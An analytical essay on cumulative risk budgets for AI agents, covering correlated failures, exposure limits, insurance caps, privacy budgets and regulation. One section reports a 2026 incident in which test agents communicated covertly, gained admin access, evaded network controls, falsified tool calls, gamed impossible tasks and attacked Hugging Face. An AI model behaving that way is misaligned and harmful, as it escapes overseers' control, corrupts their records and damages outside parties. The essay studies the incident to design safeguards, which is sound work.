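Sharing a budget also lets one agent use up the others' allowance. When one workflow misbehaved, another completed only 48% of its purchases. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the company's budget raised that share to 89%.

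### When the charges are wrong

The ledger guarantees that total charges never exceed the budget, but only if each charge is attributed to the agent that acted, all copies of the balance agree, a repeated message doesn't change the balance twice, and the charges come from a trusted source. Actual losses stay within the limit only if the charges are also high enough. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested what happens when charges are too low.

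| Change to the simulation | Runs in which losses exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Charges are half the correct amount | 32% |
| Cooperating agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The alert cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but charges rise five steps into the alert | 39% |

Charges that are too high cause a problem that a manager would notice more easily. When charges were four times the correct amount, the agents completed only 5% of the proposed purchases by value.

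Losses are correlated when recovery falls. During a price spike, suppliers might refuse to cancel orders, so every purchase becomes harder to reverse at the same time. A $15,000 purchase then loses $11,250 on average, but the ledger still charges $7,800. If such purchases used the whole budget, the company would lose about $360,000 while its ledger showed $250,000. Raising the charges helps only if the system detects the fall in recovery almost immediately. With a ten-step delay, the system did no better than with no detection.

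Mohammadi and Bindschaedler leave open how much to deduct from the budget for actions that may fail together. They suggest that operators could declare which workflows are likely to fail together, that software could look for sudden clusters of similar proposals, or that the deduction for each new action could depend on the actions already approved.

### A thousand actions with one shared fault

Suppose a group of agents takes 1,000 actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10,000. Each action's 95% value at risk is $0, as with a conformal bound on a rare loss, so it can't be used as the amount charged to the budget.

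Charging each action its expected loss of $1 gives the correct average total of $1,000. But as with the shop's five deletions, this doesn't show whether the failures are related.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Chance of any loss | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of three or more failures | About 0.015% | 0.01% |
| Loss if anything fails | Usually $10,000 | $10 million |

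If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%. Subtracting the chances of exactly zero, one and two failures gives the chance of three or more:

100% − 90.4833% − 9.0492% − 0.4521% = 0.0154%.

If one fault makes all 1,000 actions fail together, at $10,000 each, the company has a 0.01% chance of losing $10 million and otherwise loses nothing. Until that loss happened, its records would look better than they would if failures were independent.

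Mohammadi and Bindschaedler mention *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases, as an alternative to value at risk. Over the worst 5% of cases, the expected shortfall is $20 per action, or $20,000 for all 1,000 actions. That is one five-hundredth of the possible loss, because most of the worst 5% of cases are harmless.

### A charge for the shared part

Chen's entropic risk can provide a charge for the shared fault if the ledger applies it to the whole group of actions. If a fault with probability q makes n actions fail and each loses L, the group's risk is

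risk(n) = (1/γ) × ln(1 + q × (exp(γnL) − 1)),

where γ again sets the extra weight on large losses. As in the no-splitting theorem, the charge for the next action is the amount it adds to the total, risk(n + 1) − risk(n). With γ at 1/100,000 per dollar, as in the earlier deletion example, the totals are:

| Actions | Expected loss | Total charge if independent | Total charge if one fault affects all | Possible loss |
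|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | $10.52 | $17.18 | $100,000 |
| 46 | $46 | $48 | $980 | $460,000 |
| 100 | $100 | $105 | $116,000 | $1 million |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,052 | $9.08 million | $10 million |

A $1,000 budget would cover 950 independent actions but only 46 that share a fault. Most actions can fail either alone or with others, so the ledger could add a separate charge for each possibility.

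The formula requires an estimate of q, which is hard to get for a fault that may never have happened. Making the fault ten times less likely cuts the charge for 46 actions to about a tenth, but it cuts the charge for 1,000 actions only from $9.08 million to $8.85 million. A bad estimate therefore matters less for very large groups.

### A separate limit on exposure

Even with this charge, 46 actions costing $980 of budget could lose $460,000. A company that wants to limit the loss from a single fault needs a second ledger, which adds up the most that each exposed action could lose:

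sum of possible losses from actions that share a fault ≤ largest acceptable loss.

If the company can accept a loss of $500,000, it can have at most 50 of the $10,000 actions exposed to the same fault at once. This rule doesn't use a probability. The company could still take all 1,000 actions in 20 batches if it checks each batch before starting the next. Once a check shows that a batch went well, the company can remove that batch's exposure from the second ledger, which counts only what the company could still lose. If damage might take months to appear, the exposure has to stay on the ledger that long.

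It is hard to know which actions should count toward the same limit. Actions may rely on the same model, instructions, password, backup or data source, and a single action could count toward the limits for several of these. A fault that nobody has listed has no limit of its own, so a cap on total exposure is a useful fallback. Nuclear plant operators face a similar difficulty when a breakdown may also have affected duplicate equipment.

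In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argue that using more agents doesn't reduce the risk from an AI model they all share. They prove this for a mathematical model with illustrative numbers. The example of a thousand actions shows the same effect. In the worst 0.01% of cases, independent failures cost about $30 per action, while a shared fault costs the full $10,000 per action, however many actions there are. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove this risk and that companies have to limit their dependence on any one AI model before a failure occurs. An exposure limit also works in advance, and it may be easier to adopt than a second AI model.

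### How often AI systems fail together

How much these calculations matter depends on how often AI systems make mistakes together. Researchers often measure this with φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the systems always fail together.

In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two programs that rate the severity of suspicious network traffic. The first is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the second compares each record with the five most similar past records. On 82,332 test records, the first was wrong 19.3% of the time and the second 19.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of the records. Both were wrong on 13.4%, 3.53 times as many.

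A system that calls in a person only when two programs disagree will miss cases where both make the same mistake. The researchers' combined system takes the more severe rating when its programs disagree, but it still rated 1,793 records as less serious than they were. In 90.6% of these cases the programs agreed, so checking for disagreement would not have flagged them.

Language models' failures can be more closely related. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had one agent hand its work to another and checked whether each had broken the rules of its task. When both agents used the same small model from Mistral, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks where at least one did. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the association, but choosing one from another company did not weaken it significantly further. The evaluation covered 18,000 tasks, but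 some of the shared failures may have occurred because the first agent passed a problem to the second.

In *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026), two AI evaluators judged the same 720 replies. Both were wrong on 27 of them, compared with about 18 expected if their errors had been independent.

| Pair of systems | φ |
|---|---|
| Two agents using the same language model | 0.916 |
| Two programs rating network traffic | 0.612 |
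| The same two kinds of program predicting hospital readmissions | 0.283 |
| Two AI evaluators | 0.097 |

Even the lowest figure would matter if it applied to every pair in a large group. For n equally risky actions, the standard deviation of the total loss is

standard deviation for one action × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × φ)).

The standard deviation of the total loss from the thousand actions is about $3,200 if failures are independent, $31,000 if the correlation between any two failures (φ) is 0.097, and $100,000 if they always fail together. So a correlation that makes little difference to two evaluators could make the total loss about ten times as variable.

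Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also looked for agents acting alike in 38,452 public records of agent runs. On average, agents took the same type of outside action in 84% of the runs where they encountered a given malicious instruction. In ordinary tasks, the outside action they chose depended mainly on the task. A company would partly want this, since every agent asked to issue a refund should issue one. The records show that agents often act alike, but not whether the resulting losses are correlated.

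### Applying the triage result to harmful actions

Multiplying the chance of a joint failure by 3.53 won't work for every pair of agents, because the largest possible ratio depends on how often each system fails. The traffic programs were each wrong about 19% of the time, so their ratio couldn't have been much above 5, even if they had always been wrong together. For two actions that each fail once in 10,000 times, the ratio could be as high as 10,000.

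Suppose we apply the study's results to two such actions. If they were independent, both would fail once in 100 million pairs. Multiplying by 3.53 gives about once in 28 million, which hardly changes the risk. But if we instead keep the study's correlation of 0.612, both fail about once in 16,000 pairs, because

0.0001² + 0.612 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.000061.

Two summaries of the same data thus differ by a factor of about 1,700, and neither is a sound basis for a charge. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a related problem. When systems have different failure rates, φ can reverse which pair appears more closely related.

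The traffic programs also differ from agents because both answered the same question about the same record, so a confusing record could mislead both. Two agents usually take different actions, and one action may make the next more or less dangerous. The study is good evidence that different methods can share errors, but an operator would have to measure the joint failure rate for its own agents' harmful actions. If one pair in 16,000 failed jointly, the operator would need about 160,000 pairs to observe ten joint failures.

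### Harm from a combination of actions

In all these examples, each action could cause harm by itself. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which no single action would. An accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses it in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each action is ordinary, but together they disclose private information.

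Adding up separate charges would miss this, as it would in Hossain and colleagues' case of the agent that asked to email invoice rows to an auditor. One agent took every step in that case, but here the sales agent never opened the payroll system, so even a charge based on the sales agent's full history would be too low.

The gate needs a record of what all three agents have done. Suppose an email normally uses $2 of the budget and a leak would cost the company $50,000. If that record shows that the report contains payroll data and the gate estimates a 50% chance of harm, the charge is $25,000 and the email doesn't go out.

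OpenAgentFlow keeps this shared history outside the agents. It records private values when an agent reads them, looks for those values in later actions by any agent, and can block an action before it runs. In 1,220 cases taken from AgentDojo, it caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and wrongly intervened in 2.0% of safe ones. But AgentDojo tests agents one at a time, so those results are weak evidence of how well it catches harm spread across several. In a separate set of 300 cases that the researchers built themselves, it blocked 95.4% of attacks.

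OpenAgentFlow applies rules and doesn't keep a risk budget, but a budget could use the same history to decide how much risk to count for each action. It would also have the same gaps. OpenAgentFlow can't check an action that bypasses it or trace data that an agent obtained through an unmonitored route. It may also miss a summary that reveals private information without repeating any of the recorded values.

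### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that were meant to work separately joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It later asked staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an internal service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They gained access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

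The 700 were 58% of the agents that used the message board, and a much smaller share of all the agents in the test. But once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in.

These agents had a lot in common. About 95% of those involved ran on the same internal research model. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway.

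The agents also influenced one another, which the calculation with one shared fault leaves out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of the causes. An agent that had found the board was therefore much more dangerous than it had been an hour earlier, and a charge based on its past behaviour would have been far too low.

Some of these figures are approximate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the team says it may have missed errors.

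### What a shared ledger might have caught

Neither investigation tested a shared ledger, so its likely effect has to be inferred. It could have added up all the agents' use of the internal service and their contacts with outside systems. The 70,000 messages and files average only about 58 per agent over five days, which a limit on each agent might have allowed. A limit for the whole test could have been much stricter, because the agents weren't supposed to communicate at all.

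The ledger would also have needed a long window. OpenAI staff saw agents using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the internal service. The tests resumed two days later, before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to that attack until 20 July. A ledger that reset with each task or run would have lost the earlier warnings. One that covered all the runs could have blocked the July tests until somebody approved a new budget, though the people who underestimated the earlier signs might have approved it.

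The group could easily have exploited separate budgets for each agent. Coordinating agents sometimes assigned others to find agents that had nearly used up their allotted effort and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. In the same way, the group could have used up what remained of each agent's risk budget in turn.

A shared ledger would still have missed a lot. The messages travelled through a service that the agents had permission to use for something else, so a gate that didn't recognise them as messages would have charged little or nothing. Agents also got around the controls on internet access, and a ledger can't charge for actions that aren't reported to it. Many agents used the same credential for the internal service, which would have made it harder to charge each action to the right agent, although a total for the whole test wouldn't have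 required knowing which agent did what.

The ledger's records would also have needed protection. In about 7% of the agent records that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents had falsified tool calls. The cases they found were small experiments, but a ledger based on those records would have contained false entries. The agents also gained administrator access to the internal service, so a ledger stored there would have been at risk of tampering.

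Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, suffered much of the damage. A budget that counted only OpenAI's own losses would have left that damage out, even if it had recorded every action.

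## Who would set the cap, and over what period

Even if a ledger had counted the damage to Hugging Face, someone would still have had to decide how much of it was acceptable. OpenAI and Hugging Face would probably have disagreed.

The shop's owner can decide to risk $1,000 a week of the shop's own money. But if the agent deletes a customer's record, that customer may lose a warranty without having had any say in the limit. Regulators have divided the task of setting limits in different ways. In the nuclear case, the regulator approved the limit, while the market access rule requires brokers to have a limit but lets them choose the amount.

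### A limit for each part of an AI system

*CENTRY* defines AI risk as expected harm over a stated period. It divides a system's risk budget among its data, its hardware, and its models or algorithms. Each part has to stay within its own share, so an unused hardware allowance can't offset excess risk from the data. The paper calls the split a practical convention, since the parts can also cause harm together.

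CENTRY monitors the system from outside, using only its inputs and outputs, and repeats the same cycle:

1. It predicts the next interaction between the system and its surroundings.
2. It measures how unexpected the actual interaction was.
3. It infers how much risk comes from each part and rates it from 0 to 1.
4. If a rating is above its limit, it changes that part of the system, for example by cutting off a data source.
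5. It updates its predictions and its rule for choosing changes.

In the paper's example, which uses invented numbers, an AI assistant gives clinicians information about medicines. CENTRY assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant replies confidently and without a source that a pair of drugs needs no special monitoring. CENTRY rates the data risk at 0.977, above its limit of 0.3, while the other two ratings are below their limits of 0.2. CENTRY then removes an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer, which lowers the predicted data risk to 0.02.

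A rating in this example is the probability that a hidden variable is above zero. It isn't an amount of harm, so the limit of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any number of dollars or injuries. The paper tells organisations to check that a use is legal before they set a budget, but it treats the size of the budget as given.

CENTRY's budget also differs from the shop's in that it compares the current level of risk with the limit at each step, and a risky step doesn't reduce the allowance for later ones. If the limit were $1,000 of expected harm a week, a system that stayed just below it all year would cause nearly $52,000 of expected harm. One result in the paper adds up risk over time, but it counts only the excess above the limits, from the detection of a problem until its containment.

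### What a regulator would have to measure

A regulator that wanted to use CENTRY would first need a scale for measuring the size of every kind of harm. The regulator would also need access to the system's inputs and outputs, evidence linking past behaviour to its causes, and proof that the available changes reduce risk.

The hardest requirement is accuracy. CENTRY's main guarantee is that all three parts will stay within their limits for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest way to achieve this is to divide δ equally, so that the chance of exceeding a limit is at most δ ÷ 3T for each part at each step. If δ is 5% and T is 100, that is

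0.05 ÷ (3 × 100) = 1 in 6,000.

This figure has to cover both the estimated chance and any error in the estimate. A regulator can't see breaches directly, because a breach occurs when expected harm is too high, and a week of excessive risk may end without any harm. Even if it could see each one, it would need about 18,000 independent observations without a breach to support a rate this low with 95% confidence.

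The paper proposes deliberately degrading the data, restricting the hardware or substituting a less robust model, then checking whether the corresponding rating rises while the others stay steady. It also proposes measuring how quickly CENTRY detects a problem and how often it raises a false alarm. No one has yet tested the method on a large AI system or a standard benchmark, and its guarantees depend on conditions that someone would have to verify for each system.

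Records of past harm may also be unrepresentative. According to the paper, studies of two public databases of AI incidents found strong coverage of cases linked to the United States but weaker coverage of harms in many poorer countries. A regulator that estimated risk from these databases would give too little weight to people whose injuries go unreported.

### What an insurance limit caps

Insurers already limit what they pay for losses over a period. A *per-event limit* is the most an insurer will pay for one incident, and an *aggregate limit* is the most it will pay for all incidents during the policy period, often a year. Suppose the operator of an AI agent has a policy with a $1 million per-event limit and a $2 million aggregate limit. The table leaves out any share the operator has agreed to pay first.

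| Incident | Harm | Insurer pays | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $1.5 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| June | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $0 |
| September | $0.9 million | $0.2 million | $0.7 million |
| Total | $3.2 million | $2 million | $1.2 million |

In September, the insurer pays only the $200,000 left under the aggregate limit. If a fourth incident happens in November, the insurer pays nothing, but the agent can keep running. The operator owes whatever the law requires beyond the insured amount, and if it can't pay, the people harmed bear the loss.

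The aggregate limit therefore protects the insurer's money. It may discourage further harm, because an operator without cover has more to lose, but it doesn't block the next action as Chen's gate does. An insurer could require such a gate as a condition of cover, but it would still have little reason to count harm that nobody can claim for.

The insurer's payment also depends on what counts as one event. Suppose a faulty model leads the agent to cost fifty customers $40,000 each. The insurer pays $1 million if the fault counts as one event, but the full $2 million if each customer's loss is a separate event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insurers consider stating in the policy what makes several losses a single event.

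### Losses that reach many policyholders

Even with a limit on each policy, an insurer can owe a very large total if many policyholders have losses at the same time. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If an insurer has sold the $2 million policy to 1,000 businesses and 300 of them use the same faulty model, it could owe $600 million without exceeding the limit on any policy. A company that gives each of its agents a separate budget has the same problem.

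The paper recommends excluding losses that insurers can't yet cover safely, such as those caused by a failure at a model provider. This would protect insurers but leave businesses uninsured against an event that could hit many of them at once. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that exclusions widen the gap in cover but think some may be necessary.

They also want insurers to share incident records, track their total exposure to AI, and commission models of possible catastrophes. They argue that past claims are a poor basis for prices because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. Insurers could use tests of the current agent instead. The proposed tests, safety standards and monitoring could reduce harm as well as help insurers set prices.

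For the largest losses, the paper suggests several ways to spread the cost:

- a mutual insurer, owned by the AI developers it covers;
- catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens;
- special liability rules;
- government support.

In the paper's worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage erases several trillion dollars of economic output, because it triggers a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdraw cover. Many of the contributors work for insurers, brokers or related companies, which could profit from a larger market for AI insurance. That is a reason not to let insurers choose the acceptable level of harm, though it isn't a reason to reject the proposals.

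### A privacy budget that renewed every day

Differential privacy adds random noise to people's data so that an analyst can learn about a group without learning much about any one person. A privacy budget limits the total privacy loss, ε. This total is at most the sum of the losses from each piece of data a person sends.

Apple began using differential privacy in 2016 to study how people used its devices. Tang, Korolova and colleagues examined the software to find the limits Apple hadn't published (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017). Each item of data a device sent had a privacy loss of 1 or 2, within the range researchers normally use, but a device could send several items a day.

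| Type of data | Loss per item | Daily allowance of items | Daily loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links to content in apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The link feature didn't yet work on Macs, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. On iPhones with an earlier configuration, it was 14.

The allowance renewed every day, with no overall limit. Unused allowance carried over, so someone who sent no emoji data for 20 days could then send 20 items over two days. At 16 a day, the permitted loss would total 5,840 after a year.

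Those totals are far larger than they may appear, because the effect of ε is exponential. A loss of 1 lets an analyst's odds of being right about a person rise by a factor of at most 2.7, while a loss of 16 allows a factor of up to 8.9 million. In an example reported by Wired, Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, imagines a phone that reports each day whether its owner has a one-in-a-million medical condition, with an ε of 14. An analyst could be about 50% sure that the person had the condition after one report, and almost certain after the second.

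Apple strongly disputed the research, according to Wired. The daily totals are upper bounds on what the data could reveal, so Apple may have learned less. Apple didn't attach user or device identifiers to the reports, which would make it harder to combine one person's data over time. Tang and colleagues left measuring that benefit for future work.

Apple has since published some of its limits. An archived copy of its *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an ε of 4 for emoji and 2 for the types of health data people edit, with one contribution a day for each. These limits are still daily, so if the emoji figure applies to each contribution, the total ε could reach 1,460 in a year.

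If Apple had set a lifetime allowance of 16, a device that sent as much as possible would have had to stop after one day. Apple could have spread the allowance over several years, but it would have had to add so much noise to each item that it would have learned very little.

The choice of period should therefore depend on how long the harm lasts. The shop earns new revenue each week, so it may be able to absorb another $1,000 of losses. But once a person's medical condition is revealed, it doesn't become secret again when the budget resets. For harm that people can't recover from, the budget should cover the whole time they are exposed, even if shorter limits also apply. The same goes for an agent that deletes irreplaceable records, since a weekly budget would eventually let it delete them all.

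### What laws and company frameworks use instead

Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

One common measure is a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a developer promises to take a specified precaution. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out this ability through testing.

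A capability threshold doesn't account for how widely people later use the model. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each person's use carried a one-in-a-billion chance of serious harm per week, the expected number of harms would be 0.7 a week, or about 36 a year. Doubling the number of users would double that figure and use up a cumulative budget twice as fast, even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

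Law can also control which AI systems people may use and how. The EU AI Act, as *CENTRY* describes it, bans some systems and lets organisations deploy certain high-risk ones subject to requirements that include risk management. Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and wider use of audits against published standards.

None of these measures is a running total of the harm from a deployed system's actions. Incident reports could supply the data for one, but they arrive after the harm. Auditors can confirm that an operator has a working gate without establishing that its limit is low enough. A regulator could use the market access rule as a model and require every operator to set a cumulative limit, then ask auditors to check it. But an operator could meet that requirement with a very high limit unless the regulator had the power to reject it.

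Setting a common figure would be harder. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, writes in a foreword to the safety report that risk management frameworks are still immature and have few quantitative benchmarks. Regulators might start with narrow budgets for harms they can count, such as wrongly deleted records, before trying to cap all harm from an AI system.

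### Arguments about a numerical cap

An operator that runs an agent without a cap still accepts some risk. A written cap lets other people see how much risk the operator accepts and challenge it, and lets regulators and customers compare the figure from one version to the next. For example, once researchers had found the daily allowance in Apple's system, they could dispute it and see it change. In a test version of Apple's next phone software, the permitted daily loss had risen by at least 29.

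The budget may look more precise than the estimates behind it. If the true expected loss from one of the shop's deletions could be anywhere from $10 to $1,000, a weekly budget that covers ten deletions allows an expected loss of $100 to $10,000. The shop could publish this range alongside the budget. Dropping the budget wouldn't make the risk any clearer, so uncertainty is a better reason to add a limit on the number of deletions than to have no budget.

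A harder objection is that some harms don't belong on one scale. If the shop prices a leaked medical record at $100, ten leaks count the same as $1,000 of mistaken refunds. An agent that made fewer refund mistakes could then leak more records and stay within budget. Separate budgets for money, privacy and physical injury would prevent this. But they wouldn't help the shop choose between an action that risks money and one that risks privacy, and somebody would still have to set each limit.

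Even with separate budgets, the people who benefit may not be those who bear the risk. If an agent saves the shop $3,000 a week and causes its customers $500 of expected losses, there is a net benefit, but the customers haven't agreed to the exchange. Compensation would help with losses that money can repair, but it wouldn't give the customers a choice beforehand, and an aggregate insurance limit might leave some of them unpaid.

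Asking for consent isn't enough if people don't know the limit they're agreeing to. Apple asked users to opt in but didn't tell them how much privacy loss the system allowed. Outsiders such as Hugging Face may have no chance to refuse. When people can't realistically give or refuse consent to a risk, a public body has a better claim than the operator to set the maximum, and the operator can always choose a lower one.

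That body would also have to consider how the risk is distributed. A budget of $1,000 could mean an expected loss of $1 for each of 1,000 customers or $100 for each of ten. A separate limit on the risk to any one person would prevent the second case, but the ledger would have to record who bears each risk as well as which agent caused it.
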